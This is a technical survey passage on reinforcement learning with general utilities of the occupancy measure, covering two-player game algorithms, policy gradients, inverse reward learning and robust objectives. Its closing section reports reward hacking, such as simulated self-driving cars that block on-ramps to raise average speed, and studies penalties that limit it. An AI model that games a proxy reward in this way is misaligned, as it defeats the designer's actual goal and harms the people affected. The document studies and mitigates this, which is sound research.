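Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onwards. The equation holds because a return is a sum of rewards. The reward already collected adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it. Q-learning and dynamic programming both depend on this.

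A non-linear utility has no such sum. In the single state with actions *left* and *right*, the value of going left under an entropy goal depends on how often the agent goes left at the other steps. Another left lowers the entropy if the agent usually goes left and raises it if the agent usually goes right. At the fork with two branches, the value of entering the left branch depends on what the agent would do in other runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value function, the central quantity in most reinforcement learning, is not well defined for general utilities.

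### The gradient as a temporary reward

A smooth utility is almost linear over short distances, which gives algorithms a way round this problem. Let

r_d(s,a) = ∂U/∂d(s,a)

This is the rate at which U rises as the agent spends more time in the pair (s,a), given its current occupancy d. For an occupancy d′ close to d,

U(d′) ≈ U(d) + Σ r_d(s,a) [d′(s,a) − d(s,a)]

With d held fixed, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected reward plus a constant, so any standard algorithm can use the gradient r_d as a reward for improving on the current policy. Unless the utility is linear, this reward changes with the policy, because a new policy has a new occupancy and so a new gradient.

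When the objective is entropy, as in the three-room example, the temporary reward is minus the logarithm of the occupancy, up to a constant. When the objective is imitation with U = −½‖d − d_E‖², the temporary reward is d_E(s,a) − d(s,a), which is positive where the agent spends less time than the expert and negative where it spends more.

If U is concave, the right-hand side is never below U(d′), however far d′ is from d. The designer can therefore bound how far the current policy is from optimal by finding the highest expected temporary reward that any policy can earn and subtracting what the current policy earns. The best possible utility exceeds the current utility by at most this difference, so the current policy is optimal if the difference is zero.

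### A game between two players

Zahavy and colleagues turn these temporary rewards into a general method by treating the problem as a game. They minimise f = −U and work with costs, so the signs here are the opposite of theirs. For any reward r, let

g(r) = maximum over y of [U(y) − Σ r y]

where y is any distribution over state-action pairs. Apart from the signs, g is what mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of f. It is the smallest constant that lifts the expected reward to at least the height of U everywhere, so U(d) ≤ Σ r d + g(r) for every r. If U is concave and r is its gradient at d, the two sides are equal. Therefore

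U(d) = minimum over r of [Σ r d + g(r)]

Maximising the left-hand side over d becomes a game in which a policy player chooses d to make the bracket large and a reward player chooses r to make it small. The bracket is linear in d and convex in r, so the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. Once r is fixed, the policy player's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward player's best r determines the highest achievable utility but not the policy that achieves it, so training a single agent on that r is not enough. For entropy with two actions, g(r) = log(e^−r(left) + e^−r(right)), and the best choice is to set both rewards to zero. The value of the game is then log 2 = 0.693, the maximum entropy. But every policy is optimal when the rewards are equal, so training on them need not produce the policy with maximum entropy. The correct Lagrange multiplier in a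 constrained problem has the same limitation.

The players instead play K rounds, and the algorithm averages the policy player's choices. A player's regret is how much worse it did per round, on average, than the best single choice in hindsight. Let the policy player's regret be at most ε_K and the reward player's at most δ_K, and let d* be the optimal occupancy and d̄ the average of the K occupancies. The guarantee then takes three steps:

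1. Against any reward, d* gives a payoff of at least U(d*). The policy player could have chosen d* in every round, so the average payoff is at least U(d*) − ε_K.
2. The payoff is linear in d, so a fixed reward would have given the same average payoff as it gives against d̄. The lowest such payoff is U(d̄), so the actual average is at most U(d̄) + δ_K.
3. Together, these give U(d̄) ≥ U(d*) − ε_K − δ_K.

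When both players use standard algorithms, their average regret after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The average occupancy is therefore within O(1/√K) of the optimum.

Zahavy and colleagues consider two main algorithms for each player. The reward player can "follow the leader", using the gradient of U at the average of all past occupancies, or use mirror descent, which adjusts the previous reward by a small step. The policy player can find the best response by training a policy fully on the current reward, or it can make a single learning update. Many earlier methods are combinations of these algorithms.

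| Reward player | Policy player | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | Best response | Abbeel and Ng's imitation method, maximum-entropy exploration |
| Follow the leader | One learning update | GAIL, state marginal matching, DIAYN |
| Mirror descent | Best response | ApproPO |
| Mirror descent | One learning update | Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier |

A single update per round can need fewer samples than training to a full best response. With UCRL2, an algorithm that acts as if the most favourable plausible transition probabilities were true, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε², compared with at least 1/ε³ for full best responses. This comparison assumes that the reward player has the true occupancies. In practice it must estimate them, and using fresh runs for each estimate brings the total back to 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture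 that reusing old data would avoid this increase.

### Six rounds on two actions

When the reward player follows the leader and the policy player plays the best response, the game reduces to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm (1956). This algorithm maximises a concave function by repeatedly finding the corner of the polytope that is best for the current gradient and moving part of the way towards it. The next table shows the algorithm maximising entropy over two actions, starting from a policy that goes left with probability 0.9. The temporary rewards in each round are calculated from the average in the row above.

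| Round | Reward for left | Reward for right | New policy | Average share on left | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Left with probability 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 2.303 | Always right | 0.450 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.598 | Always left | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 1.003 | Always right | 0.475 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.644 | Always left | 0.580 | 0.680 |
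| 6 | 0.545 | 0.868 | Always right | 0.483 | 0.693 |

Every new policy is deterministic and has an entropy of zero, however long training continues. Only the average approaches an even split. It is at most 0.4/K away after K rounds, although its entropy falls in rounds 3 and 5.

The test for concave utilities bounds how far the average is from the optimum, even when the optimum is unknown. After round 6, the temporary rewards are 0.727 for left and 0.660 for right, so no policy can have an entropy above 0.727. The average's entropy is therefore at most 0.034 below the maximum, and the actual gap is less than 0.001.

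Some versions of Frank–Wolfe are faster than the basic one. The fully corrective version chooses the best weights for all the policies found so far instead of weighting them equally. In the example, it finds the exact optimum in round 2 by giving the first policy a weight of 5/9 and "always right" a weight of 4/9. For smooth, strongly concave utilities, its error shrinks geometrically. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed two imitation algorithms, one equivalent to the basic version and the other to the fully corrective version. The fully corrective one converged faster in their experiments.

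### Turning the average into one policy

The simplest way to use the result is to keep all K policies and pick one at random at the start of each run. The expected occupancy is then exactly d̄. To get a single policy instead, the designer can divide as usual, π(a | s) = d̄(s,a) / d̄(s). If the policies have equal weight, this is the same as

π(a | s) = Σ_k d_k(s) π_k(a | s) / Σ_k d_k(s)

The formula averages the policies' action probabilities in each state, giving more weight to policies that spend more time there. In the example with states A and B, "always stay" has d(A) = 1 and "always go" has d(A) = 0.1, so the combined policy must have d(A) = 0.55. The formula gives a probability of going of (0.1 × 1)/(1 + 0.1) = 1/11, which results in d(A) = 0.55. A plain average gives a probability of 0.5, which results in d(A) = 0.182 and is therefore wrong.

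In the two-action example, the mixture repeats the same action throughout nearly every run, while the single policy varies its actions. A designer who wants variety within a run should therefore convert the mixture into a single policy. The conversion is difficult in large environments because the formula requires each policy's occupancy in every state.

### Guarantees for maximum-entropy exploration

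Elad Hazan and colleagues applied Frank–Wolfe to exploration in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. Their algorithm needs a planner that returns a near-optimal policy for any given reward, and an estimator that measures how often a policy visits each state. In each round, the algorithm estimates the state occupancy of the current mixture of policies, computes the objective's gradient there, trains a new policy with that gradient as the reward, and adds the policy to the mixture with a small fixed weight.

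They prove that the mixture comes within ε of the best utility after about

(10β/ε) log(10B/ε)

rounds, where B is the largest possible temporary reward and β limits how fast the rewards change with the occupancy. With β = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 460 rounds. The number of states does not appear in the formula, although it affects how hard each round is.

Entropy itself does not meet these conditions, because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero. Hazan and colleagues replace it with −Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ), where σ is a small positive number that keeps the reward finite. The number of rounds then does depend on the number of states, S:

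(400 S/ε²) log(10 log S / ε)

For the three-room environment with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 564,000 rounds, and each round involves solving a reinforcement learning problem. The bound is for the worst case and very small steps, so it is a poor guide to how many rounds a typical problem needs. In the two-action example, the method came within 0.001 of the maximum in six rounds. Hazan and colleagues also ran it on several standard control tasks as a proof of concept.

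### In what sense reward is enough

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy and colleagues) shows that any algorithm that maximises rewards can solve a convex MDP, as long as something else keeps changing the rewards. The paper also proves that some convex problems have goals that no single, fixed Markov reward can express. This is consistent with the title, which refers to solving convex MDPs rather than expressing their goals in one reward.

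This lets a designer reuse software that already works well for ordinary rewards. Zahavy and colleagues recommend this approach, with the gradient of U as the reward in most cases, but they tested it only in small demonstrations on grids. The method also inherits the weaknesses of the algorithm it uses. For instance, if a temporary reward is hard to find by exploration, the method works only if the algorithm can find it.

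The result gives limited support to the idea that designers can state all their goals as rewards. Each reward in the sequence is calculated from U and the agent's past occupancy, so the designer has to choose U first, and none of the rewards describes the goal by itself. In the two-action example, an agent that kept training on the rewards from round 6 would always go right. If it trained on equal rewards, which are the reward player's best choice, any policy would be optimal. The designer must either keep updating the reward or stop training and keep the mixture. The conflict with the independence axiom also remains when the rewards change, since U still ranks the mixture above every deterministic policy in it.

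### Policy gradients and hidden convexity

Another approach is to adjust one policy gradually. A policy gradient method describes the policy with a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the objective fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient of U(d) with respect to θ is the same as for an ordinary reward, with r_d as the reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the formula for a policy that stores each action probability separately. When the shares in d sum to 1, it is

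∂U/∂π(a | s) = d(s) Q(s,a)

where Q is the ordinary action value under the temporary reward. The Bellman equation works again here, but only while that reward stays fixed.

When the objective is entropy in the example with states A and B, the fair-coin policy gives temporary rewards of 1.705 in A and 0.201 in B. Under these rewards, *stay* has a value of 5.97 and *go* has a value of 3.51. Subtracting the value of *stay* from that of *go* and multiplying by d(A) = 0.182 gives −0.448, the rate at which entropy changes as the probability of going increases. Frank–Wolfe would next compute a new policy that always stays. A policy gradient method with a step size of 0.1 only lowers the probability of going from 0.5 to 0.455, then calculates new rewards. It can therefore end with one randomised policy instead of a mixture.

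Estimates of the occupancy measure converge slowly in large spaces, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the gradient with Fenchel duality instead. Their method uses two variables, a direction x in which to change the parameters and a "pseudo-reward" z that serves as the temporary reward. For a tiny step δ, the best direction maximises the utility after the step minus (δ/2)‖x‖², a penalty that stops x from growing without limit. Duality replaces the unknown utility with expected returns under z, which the agent can estimate from sampled runs. With n runs, the error in the gradient shrinks as 1/√n.

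Gradient ascent usually guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective. Because U is concave in the occupancy but not in the policy, that point might be a local peak far below the best one. In the example with states A and B, the entropy is 0.693 when the probability of going is p = 1/9 and 0.325 when p = 1. If the entropy were concave in p, it would be at least 0.532 at p = 0.5, but it is 0.474. It still has only one peak, because it rises steadily until p = 1/9 and falls steadily after that.

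Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change can improve any policy that is not optimal, so every stationary point is a global optimum, provided that nearby occupancies come from nearby policies. They call this property of the problem hidden convexity. A small step from any occupancy d straight towards the optimal d* leads to (1 − η)d + ηd*, which is also achievable. Some small change to the policy produces this step, because nearby occupancies come from nearby policies. The step closes at least a fraction η of the gap in utility, because the utility is concave.

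Using it, they prove that the gap to the best utility shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t steps, and exponentially for strongly concave utilities. They remark that policy search can therefore be easier with a general utility than with an ordinary reward. These rates assume exact gradients and two further conditions. First, the gradient must not change too abruptly, which rules out unmodified entropy. Second, the policy's parameters and its occupancy must determine each other. Neural network policies generally do not satisfy this second condition, but it holds if the policy stores every action probability separately and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The starting-state requirement ensures that the agent can visit every state. If it never visited a state, changing its behaviour there would not affect d, so the gradient with respect to that behaviour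 would be zero.

In FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice, the gradient estimates came to point in almost the same direction as the true gradient for several utilities. The policy trained for entropy covered the grid much better than random actions did. Another test added a penalty to the utility for entering squares that carried a cost. With no penalty, the agent earned the most reward and hit the most obstacles, while the largest penalty gave the lowest cost and the lowest reward.

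### The optimum as a crowd in equilibrium

Geist and colleagues observed in 2021 that problems with a concave utility are also a kind of mean-field game, which models a very large crowd of identical agents. Each agent's reward depends on how the whole crowd is distributed, but no single agent is large enough to affect that distribution. The crowd is in equilibrium if no agent can gain by behaving differently. Here the distribution is d and each agent's reward is r_d. For entropy, agents earn more reward in less crowded rooms, and no agent gains by moving once the rooms are equally full. At an equilibrium, no policy earns more temporary reward than the current one. This is also the test for an optimal policy, so the equilibria are exactly the optima. The connection lets researchers apply methods from game theory. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024)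 uses it to work out which rewards are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that has optimised a concave utility, a problem to which standard inverse reinforcement learning does not directly apply.

### Larger environments

Almost all the early guarantees are for environments small enough that an algorithm can store a number for every state-action pair. The main obstacle to extending them to larger environments is estimating the occupancy measure. An agent can learn a value from what happens next, but the time it spends in a state depends on all the routes into that state, which makes occupancy harder to learn step by step.

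Barakat and colleagues fit a distribution to the visited states rather than counting visits to each one, choosing its m parameters to make the observed visits most likely. Multiplying this distribution by the policy's action probabilities gives an estimate of d, and the utility's gradient at that estimate is the temporary reward for the next policy update. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with m rather than with the number of states, provided that the chosen family of distributions contains the true occupancy. For concave utilities, the algorithm comes within ε of the best utility using a number of samples proportional to m/ε⁴, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples. This result also requires a version of the strong condition linking policies to occupancies.

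Barakat and colleagues tested objectives that combined a reward with imitation of an expert. In a 10×10 grid where several agents had to reach separate goals, counting visits worked reasonably well with 100 joint states but fell far behind the fitted distribution with 1,000 and 10,000. The fitted distribution also worked in a continuous navigation task and in a StarCraft II battle with three units against four, where counting was not feasible. They present these as initial tests and do not claim to beat the best methods designed for each task.

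The objective can also change over time. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that faces a new convex loss in every episode and does not know the transition probabilities. If the agent sees the whole loss function after each episode, its total regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per episode approaches zero. The algorithm achieves this by adding a bonus to the gradient for poorly explored actions. An earlier method without such a bonus worked only when the dynamics were known except for some random noise.

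Moreno and colleagues also consider bandit feedback, where the agent learns only the value of the loss at its own occupancy and must estimate the gradient from how that value varies between policies. They prove that the average regret still approaches zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities or if the environment satisfies an additional assumption. All these results are for finite sets of states and actions.

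*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, by Lin, Magd and Vaswani, extends guarantees with exploration to environments that have many states but a simple structure. The main version assumes that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. The agent only has to learn M, however many states there are. If it collects new runs for every policy, the number of runs it needs grows as 1/ε⁴. By reusing old runs, it needs only 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary rewards, plus an error that depends on the class of policies. A further version needs only φ to be known. The utility must be smooth, and the temporary reward for each pair may depend only on the time spent in that pair or in a small group of pairs.

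Lin and colleagues tested these algorithms on grids of 121 and 81 cells, with runs of 40 steps. One goal was to divide the final positions among three corners. Always ending in the same corner scores −2, and an equal division scores −1.33. The other goals were to maximise entropy and to match a heart-shaped distribution of final positions. The version that reuses data had lower average regret than the other at all five batch sizes when both had 50,000 runs for the entropy and corner tasks. The grids are much smaller than the environments the theory is meant for, the features came from the true transition probabilities, and the tests did not include competing methods.

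The methods described so far require retraining for each new utility. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues avoid this in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, from February 2026. Their agent first learns a large family of policies from recorded data, without any goal. Each policy π_z has a code z, which is a list of numbers. When the designer supplies a utility, the method tries different codes, estimates the occupancy each policy would produce, and keeps the policy with the highest estimated utility.

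An earlier method of this kind learned a family of policies, one for every ordinary reward. These policies can all be deterministic, so with two actions the family may not include the even split that maximises entropy. The new method adds a bonus for action entropy while it learns the family, so the policy for a reward can also mix actions, as in the commuter example. Each policy's code is a point in a ball, with the uniformly random policy at the centre and more deterministic policies nearer the surface.

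Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and enough capacity, the family contains a single policy, rather than a mixture, within any ε of the best for every differentiable utility. However, the theorem guarantees only that a good code exists, and the search may not find it. Their experiments included continuous tasks that methods for ordinary rewards could not solve.

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Result |
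|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues, with UCRL2 | Finite environment, known occupancies | 1/ε² samples | Mixture |
| Barakat and colleagues | Family contains the true occupancy, policies and occupancies correspond | m/ε⁴ samples | One policy |
| Moreno and colleagues | Finite environment, loss revealed after each episode | Regret of about √T | One policy per episode |
| Lin and colleagues, reusing data | Known features | 1/ε² runs, plus an error | Mixture |
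| Bagatella and colleagues | Perfect training | A good policy exists in the family | One policy |

The guarantees in the first four rows hold for concave utilities. Researchers have also begun to study utilities with an uncertain parameter, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the utility is not concave

If the utility is not concave, the gradient still gives a temporary reward, but following it may lead to a poor policy. Barakat and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point. For example, a designer who is happy with "always left" or "always right" but dislikes mixtures might use the utility (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of going left. This utility is 1 at either extreme and 0 at p = 0.5, where its slope is also zero, so the worst possible policy is a stationary point. Random errors in the gradient would normally push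 the agent away from it, and any small push is enough here. Other utilities have minor peaks that small pushes do not escape.

The two-player game can still run, but it replaces U with the lowest concave function that is nowhere below U. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the best utility then lies between the utility of the policy the game returns and the value of the game. This range may be too wide to help. For (2p − 1)², the concave function equals 1 everywhere, so all policies are equally good in the game. If it returns p = 0.5, the designer learns only that the best utility is between 0 and 1.

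The existence theorem of Bagatella and colleagues covers this case because it requires only a differentiable utility. Their family includes policies arbitrarily close to "always left", with codes near the surface of the ball. A search that tries codes from throughout the ball can find such a code without following a gradient, but the search becomes harder as the codes get longer.

DIAYN, which trains skills to differ from one another, shows that methods for non-concave utilities can work without being guaranteed to. Zahavy and colleagues derive its reward from the gradient of the skills' average divergence. If all the skills behave identically, this reward is zero everywhere and provides no incentive to change. DIAYN therefore needs some initial difference between the skills for training to enlarge.

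## What the designer must specify, and how it goes wrong

The algorithms in the previous section maximise whatever U the designer supplies. To write an ordinary reward, a designer chooses a description of the state, a discount factor and a number for each state-action pair. For an occupancy objective, the designer replaces those numbers with a function of the occupancy, and must choose its shape, the number of runs to score and often a target distribution.

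Some goals, such as a limit on working time or a driver's own style, become easier to state because they no longer need weights. No goal becomes harder to state in principle, since every reward is also a general utility. But the designer has more choices to get wrong, and mistakes are harder to spot when no state has a fixed value.

### Mistakes in the shape, the target and the state

The work-and-rest example, where the agent earns 1 for working but may work at most 30% of the time, shows how the shape can go wrong. Many learning guarantees need a smooth utility, including those in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, which treats safety limits as penalties. A designer might therefore replace the strict limit with a squared penalty on the excess:

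U = p − k max(p − 0.3, 0)²

This is highest at p = 0.3 + 1/(2k). The agent works 80% of the time if k = 1 and 35% if k = 10, and no finite k brings it down to 30%. At the 30% limit, the penalty has a slope of zero while the reward has a slope of 1, so a small violation always increases the total. A penalty proportional to the excess enforces the limit for any k above 1, but it has a kink there, so it is not smooth.

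A target distribution can reward bad behavior even if it accurately records an expert's behavior. Suppose a delivery driver spends 20% of the day in traffic jams, and the designer scores an agent by minus the squared distance between its occupancy and the driver's. The occupancy measure does not distinguish what the driver chose from what the driver could not avoid, so an agent that knows a clear road still has to spend 20% of its time in jams to get the highest score.

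The state description matters more for entropy than for a reward. Suppose an agent can divide its time freely between two rooms, and one has a screen that shows one of eight random pictures at each step. If the state records only the room, the agent maximises entropy by spending half its time in each. If the state also records the picture, eight of the nine states are in the room with the screen, so the agent spends 8/9 of its time there. With 1,000 pictures, it spends 99.9% of its time there. An ordinary reward avoids this problem because splitting a room into copies with the same reward doesn't change any policy's return. A target that gives each room half the time also avoids it, but the designer then has to know in advance which variation is meaningless.

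Other faults in the state affect every kind of objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot steps into a bucket, every cell looks like a watered tomato. Any objective, linear or not, that depends on what the robot observes would count this as success.

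The discount factor and the number of runs have already caused failures in the cautious explorer that postponed difficult terrain and the agent that tossed a coin at the fork.

### Why most reward learning assumes a Markov reward

A designer who cannot write down a goal can try to learn it from people by fitting a reward model to their comparisons or demonstrations of behaviour. Subramani and colleagues point out that reward models usually take a single transition as input and output a number. Any standard algorithm can maximise the return, which is the sum of these numbers, but this approach assumes that a Markov reward can express the goal. Subramani and colleagues call for reward learning methods that work with other formalisms, although they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general.

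The assumption can fail without an obvious error. Suppose a person prefers runs that alternate between left and right to runs that repeat one action. If the state does not record the last action, and the person makes every comparison equally often, the best-fitting model gives both actions the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

A model that takes the whole run as input could learn this preference, but comparisons between single runs are not enough to learn an objective on expected occupancy. Someone who wants a clinic to choose fairly between two patients will rate the two outcomes equally, and so will someone who doesn't care about fairness. To tell these people apart, the designer would have to ask them about policies or large collections of runs.

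### What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties with inferring a reward from demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the method needs a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, which will always be partly wrong. These difficulties matter more for learning what a person values than for imitating them, because imitation works with any reward that leads to the right behaviour, even if it is not the person's own.

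Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards an observer can rule out when the expert maximises

Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − f(d)

within known limits on cost. Here f is a convex function, called a regulariser, that the observer already knows. A common choice is minus the entropy of the expert's actions.

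Their examples have one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. The next table compares what an observer can learn about the true difference between the two rewards, which is 2.

| What the expert maximises | Share of time on the better action | Differences that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 0 or more |
| Reward plus action entropy | 0.88 | Exactly 2 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.75 on the better action | 0.75 | 1.10 or more |
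| Reward minus half the sum of squared shares | 1 | 1 or more |

Entropy makes the expert take both actions, and the ratio of their probabilities reveals the difference. A binding limit hides part of this information, because the expert would choose the same shares if the better action were worth even more. Squared shares also hide some, because this regulariser lets the expert stop taking the worse action. An observer who did not know about the limit in the third row would infer a difference of 1.10. If someone then removed the limit, the observer would predict that the expert still takes the better action 75% of the time, but the expert would take it 88% of the time.

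With more than one state, some ambiguity remains even under entropy. Give each state s any number η(s), and change the reward to

r(s,a) + η(s) − γ × expected value of η(s′)

Over a run, what the agent gains on leaving a state cancels what it lost on arriving there, so only η of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that. This change is called potential shaping, and it cannot be detected from demonstrations in a single environment.

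The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, because the cancellation depends on the old transition probabilities. For regularisers such as entropy, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward gives correct predictions for all small changes to the transitions and all cost limits only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. With several states and no restriction on the candidate rewards, demonstrations from one environment are not enough to establish that it does. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of suitable features can remove the ambiguity, and the designer can test whether it does so using the features and the known transitions.

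An observer needs less in the original environment. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, about 19,000 demonstrations of 42 steps each guarantee with 95% probability that the learned policy scores within 0.1 of the expert's score.

### When the observer does not know the shape of U

All these results assume that the observer knows f. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* shows what happens if the observer wrongly assumes that the expert simply maximises a reward. In its example, a ship's captain values port A at 10, port B at 5, port C at 1 and entering dangerous water at −100. The route to A passes close to the dangerous water. The captain is under mental strain and expects to make mistakes, so she heads for B, which allows more room for error.

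Under the captain's true reward, the only policy that maximises expected reward is the direct route to A. A method that assumes she maximises expected reward therefore rules out her true reward, however many demonstrations it is given. The paper models her as maximising expected reward minus λ KL(d ‖ d₀), where d₀ is the occupancy of a low-effort habit and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. It instead infers a reward R(s,a,d) that may also depend on occupancy, and accepts every R for which the expert's occupancy d_E is optimal when rewards are held fixed at R(s,a,d_E).

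This test checks R at only one occupancy, so a single expert reveals at most the slope of U at one point. An expert who divides her time equally between left and right might be maximising entropy, copying somebody else, or indifferent to what she does. If a third action became available, an entropy maximiser would give it a third of her time, while the imitator would ignore it. To learn the shape of U, an observer therefore needs demonstrations from several environments or strong assumptions about that shape.

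Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, make such an assumption to learn a person's attitude to risk. They assume that the person maximises the expected value of u(return), where the observer knows the reward but not the increasing function u. They suggest that most people, if offered either a certain €50 or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, would gamble if they already had €1,000 but take the €50 if they had nothing. The best action then depends on past earnings, which standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for.

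A wide range of functions u may fit the same demonstrations, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that some of them give wrong predictions after the rewards or transitions change. Demonstrations in several environments narrow the range. The environments must also involve chance, because if every action's outcome is certain, u doesn't affect the best policy and the demonstrations provide no information about risk. Lazzati and Metelli's two algorithms have guarantees for limited data, but the experiments are only a proof of concept.

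This method learns a score for each run, so it covers single-trial objectives but not functions of expected occupancy. In 2024, Santos listed unknown and underspecified objectives as a later stage of research on GUMDPs.

### Preparing for the worst plausible utility

A designer who has a rough idea of U can train a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible version. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proposed the objective

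maximise over policies: minimum over ξ in Ξ of U_ξ(d)

where ξ is a list of uncertain parameters and the designer chooses the set Ξ of possible values. Suppose the utility is −(p − ξ)², where p is the share of time on *left*, and the designer knows only that the target ξ is between 0.5 and 0.9. The robust choice is p = 0.7, with a worst score of −0.04. Aiming for 0.5 risks a score of −0.16.

Several familiar problems have this form. If U_ξ is linear and ξ is the reward, the agent optimizes for the worst reward in the set. In a constrained problem, ξ can be the penalty on each unit of cost, since the worst-case penalty is high whenever the agent exceeds its limit.

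The framework also covers mistakes in the state description. One exploration utility gives each state-action pair a feature vector and maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the vectors' average outer product, which is large only if the agent has seen every direction of variation. For two states whose feature vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the utility is the smaller of their shares of time, d(1) and d(2), so an equal division is best. If someone doubles the second state's feature vector, perhaps by changing its units, the utility becomes the smaller of d(1) and 4d(2), and the best division gives the first state 80% of the time. A designer who expects such changes can include the possible feature scales in Ξ.

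In the easiest case, the worst ξ is unique and changes smoothly with the policy, and an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and worsening ξ approaches a stationary point. But even the simple target example fails this condition, because the worst target jumps from 0.9 to 0.5 as p rises above 0.7, so the updates may swing back and forth. For such cases, the paper gives a second algorithm that penalises large changes to either the policy or ξ. Its guarantee needs a further assumption that rules out endless cycling.

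The two experiments tested convergence, one by training a language model with 70 million parameters to be helpful within a limit on a safety cost, and the other in a small synthetic environment. The objectives levelled off in both, but neither experiment measured how much better a robust policy performs than an ordinary one after the utility changes. The method also cannot protect against a mistake outside Ξ. For example, preparing for every target from 0.5 to 0.9 does not help if the right target is 0.2.

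### Reward hacking and correlated proxies

A designer can also accept that the reward is wrong and limit how far the agent can exploit it. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on its reward but badly on what the designer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are usually shorter when average speed is higher. But when an agent optimises average speed, its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

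Their definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is ρ-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The first condition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second excludes agents that are suboptimal but do at least as well as the base policy.

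The definition leads to a bound. Let X and Y be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Because their correlation is ρ,

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward, also with mean 0 and variance 1. A hacking agent raises Y through Z. How far it can raise Z depends on how far its occupancy d moves from the base policy's occupancy d₀, which the χ² divergence measures:

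χ²(d ‖ d₀) = Σ (d − d₀)² / d₀

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent's average Z is at most √χ². Rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' result:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(d ‖ d₀))]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the agent must move further from the base policy, to χ² = 4, for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out hacking.

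This suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ²(d ‖ d₀), with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. With this λ, any policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective also has a higher true return. The square root of χ² is a weighted straight-line distance from d₀, so the objective is a concave utility. The designer still has to estimate ρ, which requires some information about the true reward. There may also be no policy that scores higher than the base policy.

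### Penalising actions or occupancy

The more common safeguard compares the probabilities of actions in each state. It is easier to calculate, but small changes in these probabilities can lead the agent to very different states. In the two-state example, let γ = 0.99 and let the base policy leave A with probability 0.001 at each step. The base policy then spends 9% of its discounted time in B, while a policy that leaves with probability 0.01 spends 50% there. The average KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.007, but the divergence between their state occupancies is 0.55.

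Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its individual actions looked similar, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to give a general lower bound on the true reward.

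The choice of divergence matters as well. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a state that the base policy rarely visits.

| Base policy's share of time in the state | KL(d ‖ d₀) | √χ²(d ‖ d₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 500 |

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of a state's rarity, so a high enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for very strange behaviour.

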